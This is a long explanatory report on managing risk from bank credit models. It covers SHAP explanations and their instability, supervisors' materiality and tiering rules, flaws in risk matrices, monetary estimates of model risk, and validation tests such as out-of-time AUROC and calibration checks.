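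Pérez-Cruz and colleagues class decision trees as inherently interpretable, because a reader can follow the branches. They also cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes at once. Each tree in a boosted model may be readable, but a reader would have to follow hundreds of them and add up the results.

Banks use several techniques to explain a model's output after the fact. LIME makes small changes to an applicant's data and fits a simpler model to the resulting predictions. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision, for example "we would have approved the loan if your debts were 15% lower". SHAP, the best-known technique, assigns each input a share of the prediction. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that feature importance and SHAP are the methods UK financial firms use most.

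These explanations can expose errors that accuracy figures don't show. If gambling turns out to be a major reason for refusals, someone may look at the payments in that category and find the charity lottery. Lenders also need explanations for applicants, because US law requires them to give specific reasons when they refuse credit (Lin and Wang, 2025, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*).

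### How Shapley values work

SHAP is an application of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, or features, and the payoff is the prediction. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and all other features have values from a reference group of borrowers. The second bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when feature i also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket is a weight that makes every order of adding the features count equally.

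Suppose the loan model used only two features, income and missed payments. It predicts a 12% default risk for an applicant who has a low income and a missed payment. It would predict 4% with only the low income, 6% with only the missed payment, and 2% with neither. The reference group consists of borrowers with an ordinary income and no missed payments. With two features, both weights are ½, so the contributions in percentage points are:

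- Income: ½ × (4 − 2) + ½ × (12 − 6) = 4
- Missed payment: ½ × (6 − 2) + ½ × (12 − 4) = 6

The contributions add up to 10 points, the difference between this applicant's 12% and the reference group's 2%. The low income alone would add 2 points, and the missed payment alone would add 4. The remaining 4 points arise only when the two occur together, and the formula splits them equally between the two factors. Someone who sees only the final figures cannot tell that the model contains this interaction.

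The contributions also depend on the reference group. The table shows them for the same applicant, model and prediction of 12%.

| Reference group (no missed payments) | Average prediction for the group | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have ordinary incomes | 2% | 4 points | 6 points |
| Half have ordinary incomes, half have low incomes | 3% | 2 points | 7 points |
| All have low incomes | 4% | 0 points | 8 points |

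None of these calculations is wrong. A comparison with borrowers on ordinary incomes helps explain why the applicant is riskier than a typical customer. A comparison with low-income borrowers explains only why the applicant is riskier than others with similar earnings. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that different reference data define different Shapley values, so the choice of data is a modelling decision. If the bank does not record that choice, nobody can interpret the figures properly.

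When features are correlated, two models can also make identical predictions but have different explanations. Suppose the bank has two records of missed payments, one from its own files and one from a credit bureau, and they agree for every borrower. One version of the model uses only the bureau's record and another uses the average of the two, so their predictions are the same for everyone. With ordinary-income borrowers as the reference group, the explanation of the refusal for the first version is still 6 points for the missed payment and 4 for income. For the second version, it is 3 points for each record and 4 for income, which makes income the largest single reason for the refusal.

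The bank can deal with this by adding up the contributions of features that measure the same thing. A harder problem is that the calculation mixes the applicant's values with those of other borrowers. When the two records conflict, it needs predictions for borrowers who could not exist and do not appear in the data, and a boosted model's predictions for them may be more or less arbitrary.

### Experiments on explanations of credit models

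Calculating a feature's SHAP value exactly requires 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of features, where n is the number of features in the model. With 40 features, that is about 550 billion sets, so general-purpose SHAP programs use samples instead. Hwang and colleagues tested how much the explanations from such a program change from one run to the next. They used four datasets, including German Credit (988 cases, 16 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 cases, 10 features). They trained five types of model, from single decision trees to neural networks, and explained each prediction five times, using a new reference sample of 100 cases each time.

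In one striking example from the German data, a neural network confidently predicted that an applicant was a bad credit risk. In one run of the explanation, the three most important features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, with the same model and applicant, they were savings, the state of the applicant's current account, and credit history. The researchers found substantial disagreement across datasets and types of model, even for confident predictions. Retraining the models with different seeds generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, while rerunning the explanation caused more on the larger ones.

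A bank could reduce the variation by using larger reference samples, but this takes more computing time. A single set of explanations for 9,000 Give Me Some Credit cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Summarising the reference data into a few typical cases also made the explanations more consistent, but they could then differ from those for the full data and so be misleading.

Lin and Wang's experiment is closer to the example bank's situation because it used boosted trees. They trained 100 models on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, with the same settings but different random seeds, and ranked 79 features by their overall SHAP importance in each model. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.9775. The credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models.

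The overall figure is high, but ranks in the middle of the list varied a lot. One feature, which records whether the customer was using revolving credit in August 2005, had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The top five also varied, and included the size of one earlier payment in 51 models but not in the other 49. Retraining on identical data might therefore change a bank's published "top five". Lin and Wang conclude that lenders should look more closely at features with unstable ranks before using them in explanations to customers. However, they measured importance across all accounts, so the experiment does not show how much the reasons given to one applicant would vary.

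The type of model probably matters too. In a fraud detection experiment, *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) compared SHAP feature rankings from 30 random subsamples. Agreement was 0.99 for boosted trees but only about 0.5 for two kinds of neural network. Part of the difference may come from the explanation method, because the experimenters used a different version of SHAP for each kind of model. They consider agreement above 0.7 good enough for regulatory documents, but this is their own threshold, and the American guidance they had in mind, SR 11-7, is no longer in force.

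A model's explanations can stay stable while its environment changes. *CredWise* (2026) tested a credit risk model and found a correlation of 0.996 between its feature importance rankings for 2017 and 2018, so the model relied on much the same features in both years. Over the same period, the distribution of some inputs shifted away from the training data. The largest shift was in the share of available credit that borrowers were using.

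For the example bank, this evidence favours boosted trees over a neural network, at least for explanations. But a SHAP chart alone does not justify rating the loan model's explainability as good. The developers should also be able to show that the main reasons stay the same when they change the seed and the reference group.

### The choice between simple and complex models

If a simple model performs as well as a complex one, the bank has little reason to accept the extra inherent risk. Anyone can read a scorecard's points directly, whereas a SHAP chart is a separate calculation that may not match how the model works. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in a 2019 article urged people making high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes.

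The usual argument for complex models is that they predict better, and that wrong predictions also do harm. A clear explanation of the lender's mistake does not help a borrower who was given an unaffordable loan. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that complex models may perform better, but do not quantify the difference for credit models. They also cite a report in which OSFI and the Global Risk Institute state that complex models do not always perform better.

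Lin and Wang's results show that the random seed alone can cause small differences in accuracy between models. They trained 100 models that differed only in the seed and measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models ranged from 0.774 to 0.781. Lin and Wang did not train a scorecard, so their experiment cannot show whether boosted trees are more accurate than one. But if a developer tried 100 seeds and reported the best result, up to 0.007 of the model's apparent lead over a scorecard could be luck. A bank should instead compare the scorecard with the model's average AUROC over many seeds, using loans from a later period.

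Suppose the example bank does this and finds that, for the same amount of lending, 3.2% of borrowers would default with the best scorecard and 3.0% with the boosted trees. The boosted trees would then save £720,000 a year. A hidden fault that raised the default rate by one percentage point would cost £3.6 million a year, five times as much. If the chance of such a fault in a given year is 20 percentage points higher with the boosted trees than with the scorecard, the expected saving disappears. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but to choose between the models on expected savings, the bank only needs to judge whether the difference is above or below 20 percentage points.

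The result also depends on how good the simple model is. If developers compare new boosted trees with a ten-year-old scorecard, much of the gain may come from newer data. A fairer comparison would use a simple model built on the same data, with a few hand-picked interactions. The simple model could also be a generalised additive model, which estimates a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with alternatives under widely different conditions.

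They would go further and let banks use some complex models that fall short of the normal explainability standard, provided they perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a way to stop using the model quickly. For models that determine regulatory capital, supervisors might allow complex methods only for certain kinds of loan, or set a stricter minimum for the resulting capital figures.

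This seems a sensible compromise, because it allows the more complex model but requires evidence to justify it. The loan model might not qualify on the figures above. A gain of 0.2 percentage points is worth having, but it is significant only if it persists across random seeds and time periods.

### Supervisors' work and firms' understanding

Supervisors have mostly treated explainability as part of other requirements. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, and found that only a couple of the documents mentioned it explicitly. They also noted that a model that is hard to explain tends to get a higher risk rating, which leads to stricter requirements, including those that depend on being able to explain it. SR 26-2, which appeared seven months later, does not list explainability as a separate factor in inherent risk. It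 mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to validate a model's design when the model's theory is hard to evaluate.

In May 2025, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, set up the AI Consortium to discuss such problems with industry. Financial Institutions News reports that the consortium's work on explainability concerns generative AI. But in a 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, the Bank of England said the consortium is studying uses of AI that could matter for financial stability, such as credit risk assessment.

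The two regulators also survey firms about AI every two years. The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 86% of them were using AI. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the figure was 75%. The regulators warn against comparing the surveys too directly, because the firms and the questions differ.

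Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire and reported on themselves, so the figures are only a rough guide to the industry, but firms have little reason to understate how well they understand these systems. DIGIT adds that 34% named limited transparency as a major obstacle to using external AI.

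A bank that buys its loan model may be unable to find out how the supplier tuned it, whether the training data included people like the bank's own applicants, or when the model last changed. Supervisors disagree about how banks should handle these gaps. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validators may have to work with the best information available. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and says a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it.

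## Combining materiality and inherent risk into a tier

The loan model's inherent risk is high, but its tier also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Supervisors call this materiality and measure it in different ways.

### Exposure and purpose

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies divide materiality into exposure and purpose. Exposure is the significance of a model's output to the bank's business decisions. It tends to be greater for larger portfolios, and a bank can quantify it, for example as the £600 million of lending that depends on the loan model each year. Purpose is a qualitative judgement about the model's nature and importance. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. Overall model risk then reflects inherent risk "in the context of model materiality".

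A model can score high on exposure and low on purpose, or the reverse. One that values £20 million of derivatives for a regulatory return has little exposure but an important purpose. One that decides which of two million customers see an advertisement for savings accounts reaches many people for a modest purpose. The agencies consider more rigorous oversight appropriate if either exposure or purpose makes a model highly material.

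The Bank of England makes a similar division but allows more measures of size: exposure, book or market value, or the number of customers to whom the model applies. The choice of measure can change which of two models ranks as larger. Suppose one model sets overdraft limits of £50 for a million people, and another helps the bank lend £500 million to 40 companies. The second is ten times as large by value, but the first applies to 25,000 times as many customers. To assess purpose, the PRA asks firms to consider how important the model is to business decisions and how it could affect the firm's solvency and financial performance.

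OSFI combines a model's vulnerabilities and the materiality of its effects in a single model risk rating. It calls this combination inherent risk, whereas the American agencies use that term only for the model's own features. A bank that operates in both Canada and the United States therefore needs to check which definition each office used before comparing their "inherent risk" ratings.

OSFI's quantitative factors include a portfolio's growth as well as its size. Growth matters for new products because a £20 million pilot that doubles every year reaches £160 million after three years. The qualitative factors include the model's purpose, its complexity or autonomy, and the reliability of its data. Banks may group the factors under other headings, such as "uncertainty and impact", but OSFI wants clear, measurable criteria for each.

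### Reliance in Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a paper in December 2024 on good practice in managing AI models. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, MAS also wanted banks to assess AI's impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, taking into account how much autonomy the AI has and how far humans are involved.

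The draft guidelines of November 2025 included the same three factors, according to the press release in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026 and that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capabilities a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The final text may differ from the draft, so a bank should check the current wording before it copies the three factors into its policy.

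Two models with the same size and purpose can differ in how much a bank relies on them. Suppose two banks each use the loan model for £600 million of lending. At one, a computer uses the score to accept or reject applicants, while at the other, an underwriter sees the score and makes the decision. The second bank relies on the model less if its underwriters use their own judgement, but if they overrule only one score in a hundred, they may just be following the model. The bank could test this by giving them some applications without the score. If they then disagree with the model much more often, they have been following it.

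The Singapore draft distinguished inherent from residual risk materiality, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. A bank that does the same can easily count the underwriter's review twice, because the review is also a control. It might lower its reliance score because an underwriter reviews each case, then cite the same review as a reason why residual risk is low. It could avoid this by scoring reliance as if staff always followed the model, and considering the review only at approval.

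### Harm to customers that costs the bank little

Suppose the example bank uses another model to choose which customers in financial difficulty to offer a payment holiday (a few months without repayments). The model covers 4,000 people who owe £8 million in total. It fails to select 300 people who should have received an offer. Each of them gets a missed payment on their credit record and pays £40 in late fees, so the bank collects £12,000 as a result of its own mistake.

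Under SR 26-2 this model would probably get a low rating. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define model risk by adverse financial consequences without specifying whose, but they define exposure by the bank's decisions and the impact on its business, and an £8 million portfolio is small for this bank. An assessor could argue that the model has an important purpose because it helps manage credit risk, but that argument doesn't take the 300 customers into account.

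The British scheme captures more of the harm, though mostly indirectly. It considers the number of customers, but 4,000 is small next to the loan model's 60,000, and the mistake hardly affects the bank's solvency. The Bank of England also counts breaches of law and damage to reputation, and lets firms consider bias, meaning an imbalance in data or design whose results could have ethical or social implications. Oddly, bias counts towards the model's complexity rather than its materiality, so a simple rule that treats people unfairly might score low on both.

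Canada and Singapore consider harm to customers more directly. OSFI lists customer impacts and regulatory risk among its qualitative factors, although it defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact and gives the factors no weights. Singapore's 2024 paper on good practice named customers alongside the bank and other stakeholders. Its draft guidelines also covered the impact on customers, according to Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026).

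It seems better to score harm to customers separately when setting the tier than to rely on it eventually leading to a fine. The tier decides whether anyone looks closely at a model at all, and when a mistake harms customers but makes the bank money, the bank's financial results give no warning. There is a case for leaving customers out, since the PRA and the American bank supervisors are mainly concerned with whether banks are safe and sound, and other rules protect consumers. Validators who spend a month on a payment holiday model also have less time for the models that keep the bank solvent.

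### What follows from calling a model immaterial

Under SR 26-2, a bank may decide that a model is immaterial based only on exposure and purpose, not complexity, so even a large neural network can qualify. The bank may then do little more than monitor the model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies do not require anyone to approve that decision.

OSFI wants banks to have a robust process for approving and tracking each exemption for a model of negligible risk. Banks don't have to include these models in their inventory, so a bank that exempts a model needs a separate record of it. Banks should also survey the business regularly to update the status of existing models, which gives them a chance to notice when an exempt model has become important.

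The Bank of England's principles cover all models, but banks can apply them less rigorously to those in lower tiers.

A model's rating affects more than its validation. In Canada, it also determines how much documentation the bank needs, who can approve the model, how closely the bank monitors it and how soon the bank rates it again. If the example bank followed this approach and rated the payment-holiday model too low, a junior manager might approve it based on a two-page description, and the bank might not reconsider the rating for years.

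An American bank could easily copy the Canadian safeguard. For each model it rates immaterial, it could record the reason, who approved the rating, and when the rating expires, for example when the model covers more than £20 million of loans or 10,000 customers.

### The ratings of three models

The scores, weights and cutoffs in this example are illustrative, and no regulator prescribes them. The bank scores each model from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on five factors. Exposure is 1 for portfolios below £100 million, 2 up to £1 billion, and 3 above that. Purpose is 3 if the model decides who gets credit or meets a regulatory requirement. The other three factors are complexity, weaknesses in the data, and opacity (how hard the model is to understand).

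The loan model scores 2 for exposure and 3 for purpose. It scores 3 for both complexity and opacity because it is a boosted-tree model. Its data score 2 because the bank has plenty of records but none for applicants it rejected. The second model is a simple formula that calculates the capital the bank must hold against £5 billion of loans. The third is a neural network that the bank uses to forecast morning phone calls.

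| | Loan model | Capital model | Phone forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Purpose | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Complexity | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Data | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Opacity | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of all five | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Average of exposure and purpose | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose tier 1, which gets the closest checks, starts at an average score of 2.5, and tier 2 starts at 1.5. The loan model is in tier 1. The capital model is only in tier 2 and scores lower than the phone forecast, even though its errors could leave the whole bank short of capital, while a wrong forecast leaves some callers waiting.

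Averaging produces this result because low scores for inherent risk can offset high scores for materiality. Three of the five factors concern inherent risk, so they carry 60% of the weight. Even a model with the highest possible materiality cannot reach tier 1 unless its three inherent risk scores add up to at least 7 out of 9. Complexity and opacity also overlap, because a model with hundreds of trees is nearly always hard to understand. The loan model therefore gets two high scores for much the same property.

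A rule that high materiality always means tier 1 works better than giving materiality and inherent risk equal weight, which would raise the capital model's average only to 2.0. If "high" means an average of at least 2.5 for exposure and purpose, the rule moves the capital model to tier 1 and keeps the loan model there. Without the rule, an assessor impressed by the loan model's SHAP charts could lower its opacity score from 3 to 2, which would reduce its average to 2.4 and move it to tier 2.

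The rule adds validation work. If 30 of the bank's 200 models are highly material but simple, and a tier 1 validation takes 35 working days longer than a tier 2 validation, moving those 30 from tier 2 to tier 1 would add 1,050 working days, or about five years of one validator's time. The bank can reduce the extra work by using the tier to decide how thorough and independent the validation must be, and the inherent risk scores to decide which tests to run. For the capital formula, validators would check every assumption and recalculate the results, but they would not need to test whether SHAP explanations are stable.

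Responding to the Singapore draft, the financial trade association ASIFMA (2026) also warned against using complexity as a primary driver of risk categories. It argued that risk arises from how a firm uses AI, how much the firm relies on it and what the impact could be. ASIFMA's members would save work if MAS agreed, since many of their AI systems are complex, but the capital model supports their point. Complexity should still count, because it makes errors more likely and harder to find. The Bank of England also states that the risk of an individual model increases with its complexity.

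A separate score for harm to customers also needs its own rule, because averaging can dilute it. Suppose the payment-holiday model scores 2 for purpose and 1 for each of the other four factors, an average of 1.2. Adding a score of 3 for customer harm raises the average only to 1.5, barely enough for tier 2. If the bank considers the harm serious, it should set a minimum tier for any model with a customer-harm score of 3.

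Good controls do not justify lowering the loan model's tier. OSFI does not expect residual risk, the risk that remains after controls, to drive the main oversight of a model. If residual risk did, a bank could cite its thorough monitoring as a reason to reduce it.

### Criticisms of risk matrices

A scheme that combines scores into a tier is a form of risk matrix. The usual matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the best-known objections in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

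A risk matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. Suppose a bank calls the chance of a serious fault "high" above 50% and the resulting loss "high" above £5 million. It rates a model medium if one value is high and low if neither is. A model just below both thresholds is then rated low, while a model with a chance just above 50% and a much smaller loss is rated medium.

| | Chance of a fault | Loss from the fault | Expected loss | Rating |
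|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65% | £1 million | £650,000 | Medium |
| Model B | 40% | £4 million | £1.6 million | Low |
| Model C | 10% | £6.5 million | £650,000 | Medium |

Model B has by far the largest expected loss and the lowest rating. Cox showed that when likelihood and severity move in opposite directions, as they do here, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Banks may well be in this position, because they tend to keep the models that determine their capital simple and may try out new methods on small portfolios first. The models most likely to fail are therefore often those that would do the least damage.

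Cox also objected that matrices put very different risks in the same category. In this bank, possible losses of £6 million and £600 million would both count as "high". Cox estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Two people can also put the same risk in different categories, because the categories depend on judgement when the consequences are uncertain.

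Averaging the scores also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, and a step in exposure as equal to a step in opacity. The scores only give an order, so they do not justify treating an extra £500 million of lending as exactly as important as a model being harder to explain.

Some researchers have tried to improve risk matrices rather than abandon them. E. S. Levine's 2012 article *Improving Risk Matrices* recommends logarithmic scales, on which each category covers, for example, ten times the range of the one below. If likelihood and severity both use such scales, adding their scores roughly corresponds to multiplying likelihood by severity, which gives the expected loss. Nijs Jan Duijm's 2015 article *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* suggests replacing the cells with a diagram with continuous scales, so that a loss of £600 million no longer looks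 the same as one of £6 million.

A more basic defence of using ratings is that banks can seldom calculate expected losses reliably. The figures in the table depend on precise probabilities of a fault, and a bank rarely has enough similar failures on record to estimate them. An invented probability of 40% may mislead a committee more than a rating of "medium" because it looks like a measurement.

Tiers also have a narrower purpose than many matrices. A bank uses them to decide how closely to examine each model, not which fault to repair first, so a rough classification may be good enough. This defence is weaker when a rating is too low because, as with the recovery model, the mistake may go unnoticed. Cox's objections are therefore a good reason to check the lower tiers with another measure, most obviously an estimate in money.

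### An estimate in money

For the loan model, the simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

extra loss = lending × error in the default rate × share of each defaulted loan that the bank loses

If the model underpredicts defaults by one percentage point, the result is the £3.6 million a year used in earlier examples (£600 million × 0.01 × 0.60). Unlike a score of 2.6, this figure can be compared with the bank's profit or the cost of a more thorough validation.

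The estimate doesn't account for how likely such an error is. It also covers only one year's lending and defaults within a year of each loan. If the bank took 18 months to notice the problem, it would have made £900 million of loans using wrong predictions, and the extra loss would be £5.4 million. That figure still leaves out loans that default after their first year.

The model can also choose the wrong borrowers while predicting the average correctly. Suppose 2,000 of the accepted applicants have a 10% chance of default, and a better model would have replaced them with 2,000 rejected applicants whose chance is 3%. The bank has 140 more defaults than it would have had with the better model, at a cost of £840,000. Yet the formula shows no error if the model predicted an overall default rate of 3.0% and 3.0% of borrowers defaulted.

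Overprediction costs money too. If the model overestimates risk and the bank turns away 3,000 good customers who would each have brought in £500, the bank loses £1.5 million. This loss is easy to miss because it never appears in the accounts. The formula also leaves out fines, harm to customers, misuse of the model, and simultaneous errors in other models.

Monetary amounts are less useful for comparing models with different purposes. Suppose the capital model puts the bank's capital requirement at £400 million when it should be £440 million. The £40 million is a shortfall in capital rather than a loss. It may cost the bank nothing in a good year, but it could determine whether the bank survives a severe recession. Ranking the two models by these figures would put the capital model first, which is probably right, but the £40 million and the £3.6 million measure different things.

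### Published methods for quantifying model risk

Banks sometimes need a figure to set the size of an allowance for risk, as well as to make comparisons. For example, OSFI lists capital reserves and more conservative models among the ways to manage the risk that remains after review, and a bank using either must decide how much to allow.

Statistical error is the easiest part to calculate. If 3.0% of 60,000 past borrowers defaulted, and the defaults were independent of one another, the standard error of that rate is

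√(0.03 × 0.97 / 60,000) = 0.0007

or 0.07 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 2.86% to 3.14%, which corresponds to roughly £0.5 million of losses in either direction. An error of a full percentage point is 14 times the standard error, so chance in the sample would almost never cause it. It would have to come from something the calculation assumes away, such as a recession that affects many borrowers at once or a change in who applies.

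Capital rules are meant to cover some of these other causes. Under the European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines on estimating default probabilities, banks should add a margin of conservatism to their estimates. The margin has separate parts for known weaknesses in the data or method, for changes such as new lending standards, and for general estimation error. A bank might add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points to a default rate of 3.0% and calculate its capital using 3.6%. It can calculate the last part in the way shown above, but the other two depend much more on judgement. The margin changes only the capital calculation, so it doesn't help applicants whom the model wrongly refuses.

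Another method measures how far reasonable models disagree. Rama Cont's 2006 paper *Model Uncertainty and Its Impact on the Pricing of Derivative Instruments* proposes taking several models that fit the market prices of traded options and using each to value another instrument. The gap between the highest and lowest values is the measure of model uncertainty. Loans to individuals have no such market prices, so the example bank would have to choose models that fit past defaults about equally well. If three of them predicted default rates of 2.8%, 3.0% and 3.3% for next year's borrowers, the gap of 0.5 percentage points would be worth £1.8 million.

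*Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson et al., 2016) compares the highest and lowest forecasts from common market risk models. The forecasts were similar in calm periods but differed much more when markets were in distress. A bank that measures its model risk in a calm period may therefore set aside too little capital for market distress.

Models can agree and still be wrong. All three of the bank's models were trained on data from borrowers it accepted, so they may make the same mistake about people it used to reject. A wider range of models would help only if some of them used different data.

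A third approach does not require a list of rival models. Paul Glasserman and Xingbo Xu's 2014 paper *Robust Risk Measurement and Model Risk* starts with one model and searches for the most damaging alternative within a set distance of it. The distance is relative entropy, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a predicted default rate p and an alternative rate q, it is

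D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

When p is 3%, the distance to a true rate of 4% is about 0.0016, and the distance to 5% is about 0.0057. The worst-case extra loss is £3.6 million if the bank allows only the smaller distance and £7.2 million if it allows the larger one.

For a single default rate, this is only a complicated way of choosing how bad the worst case should be. It is more useful for a portfolio with many related risks, where the search can find the combination of changes that would hurt the bank most. In either case, the bank has to choose the distance. The bank could set it just large enough to include the worst year on record, but the next recession may be worse.

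All of these methods also take the model's use as given. None would have revealed that pricing managers were applying a one-year default rate to seven-year loans.

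## What validation contributes to the assessment

The estimate that a faulty loan model could cost £3.6 million a year assumes that the model underpredicts defaults by one percentage point. Validators can replace that assumption with a measured error. They can also tell the assessor which parts of the model they could not test, so that the bank does not treat those parts as sound just because nobody found a fault in them.

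The Federal Reserve and other agencies divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, which mostly happens after the model is in use. The Bank of England covers the design and the developers' evidence under "independent review", and adds process verification, which checks that a bank's systems run the model as intended. SR 26-2 does not list this check separately, although the 2011 guidance included it in monitoring. American banks still need it, because good test results are of little use if the live system runs something other than the tested model.

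### Conceptual soundness

Validators start with the design because some faults do not show up in any performance test. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies want them to assess the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the qualitative judgements and the selection of data.

The developers may have chosen the wrong outcome to predict. Suppose 3% of one group of borrowers default in the first year and another 1% later, while 2% of a second group default in the first year and another 6% later. A model trained on first-year defaults ranks the second group as safer, although 8% of its members eventually default, compared with 4% of the first group. Testing the model against first-year defaults would only confirm this ranking.

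Developers can also train a model on information that the bank will not have when it makes a decision. A database of past loans might contain the number of calls each borrower received from the debt collection team. Borrowers with five calls nearly always defaulted, so the model looks very accurate, both on the training data and on later loans. But new applicants have not received any calls, so the model loses its best predictor when the bank starts using it. Validators can find this error, known as leakage, by checking when the bank recorded each input.

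Little theory explains why a particular split in a boosted tree should exist, so validators can instead look for relationships that make no sense. If the predicted risk falls when the number of missed payments rises from three to four, the reason may be that the bank lent to only a few people with four missed payments, all of whom had unusually high incomes. The Bank of England expects documentation detailed enough for an independent expert to reproduce the model's results, and validators can test the documentation by trying to reproduce them.

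This part of validation seldom produces a figure in pounds, but it shows the assessor the conditions under which the other results hold. For example, it may show that the model suits loans of up to five years to people with at least a year of credit history.

### Whether the system runs the approved model

Developers usually build a model using tidy tables of past data. The live system must assemble the same inputs within seconds from an application form, the bank's own records and a credit bureau, and a different team often writes its software. The Bank of England asks firms to verify the inputs, the calculations and the reports based on the output. Owners, users and validators share responsibility for these checks.

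The most direct test is to run the same applications through the development and live versions of the model and compare the scores, which should be identical apart from rounding. Suppose the credit bureau has no record for 2% of borrowers, or 1,200 people, and the live system treats them as having missed no payments. The model then predicts that 3% of them will default, when the true figure is 8%. The bank has 60 more defaults than it expected, at a cost of £360,000.

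A small comparison could easily miss a fault that affects few applications. If the fault affects 2% of applications, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. With a sample of 300, the chance falls to 0.2%. Validators can also deliberately pick unusual cases, such as applicants with two jobs or no credit history.

### Out-of-time testing and ranking

When developers hold back a random tenth of their loans for testing, those loans come from the same years as the training data, so the model might do well on them and still fail when the economy or the mix of applicants changes. Out-of-time testing uses later loans, which is closer to how the bank will use the model.

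The later loans must be at least a year old, because the bank has to wait that long to see whether a borrower defaults within a year. Suppose the developers trained the loan model on loans from 2021 to 2023. Validators working in December 2026 could test it on the 20,000 loans that the bank made from July to October 2025. But four months cover only one state of the economy, and the Bank of England expects developers to test performance in a variety of economic and market conditions. Validators could add other periods, including earlier ones if the bank has kept the data.

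One question is whether the model can tell risky borrowers from safe ones, which statisticians call discrimination (in a sense unrelated to unfair treatment). A bank can make its cutoff stricter or looser. At each cutoff, it would reject a certain share of future defaulters and a certain share of borrowers who would have repaid. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first share against the second for every possible cutoff, and the area under it is the AUROC, the measure in Lin and Wang's experiment. Ties count as half:

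AUROC = P(defaulter's score > non-defaulter's score) + ½ × P(equal scores)

Suppose two defaulters had predicted risks of 8% and 3%, and three borrowers who repaid had predicted risks of 5%, 2% and 1%. Pairing each defaulter with each borrower who repaid gives six pairs. The defaulter has the higher predicted risk in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

If the loan model scores 0.78 on the 20,000 later loans, of which 720 defaulted, Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula gives a standard error of about 0.01. A fall from 0.79 in development to 0.78 could therefore be chance, but a fall to 0.70 would be too large to be chance.

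The AUROC has two weaknesses as evidence for the assessor. It counts every pair of borrowers equally, including pairs so safe that the bank would accept both, although the decisions that matter are near the cutoff. It also covers only people who received loans. To get closer to a monetary figure, validators can set two models to accept the same share of these borrowers and compare the number of defaults among those each model accepts.

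### The calibration test

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often borrowers default. The loan model predicted that 600 of the 20,000 later borrowers (3.0%) would default, but 720 did.

Validators first ask whether chance could explain the gap. If the prediction is right and borrowers default independently of one another, the standard error of the number of defaults is

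√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(20,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 24

The gap of 120 is about five standard errors. Under these assumptions, a gap this large in this direction would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. The formula uses the same 3.0% risk for every borrower, but individual predictions vary, so the true standard error is slightly smaller and the result a little stronger.

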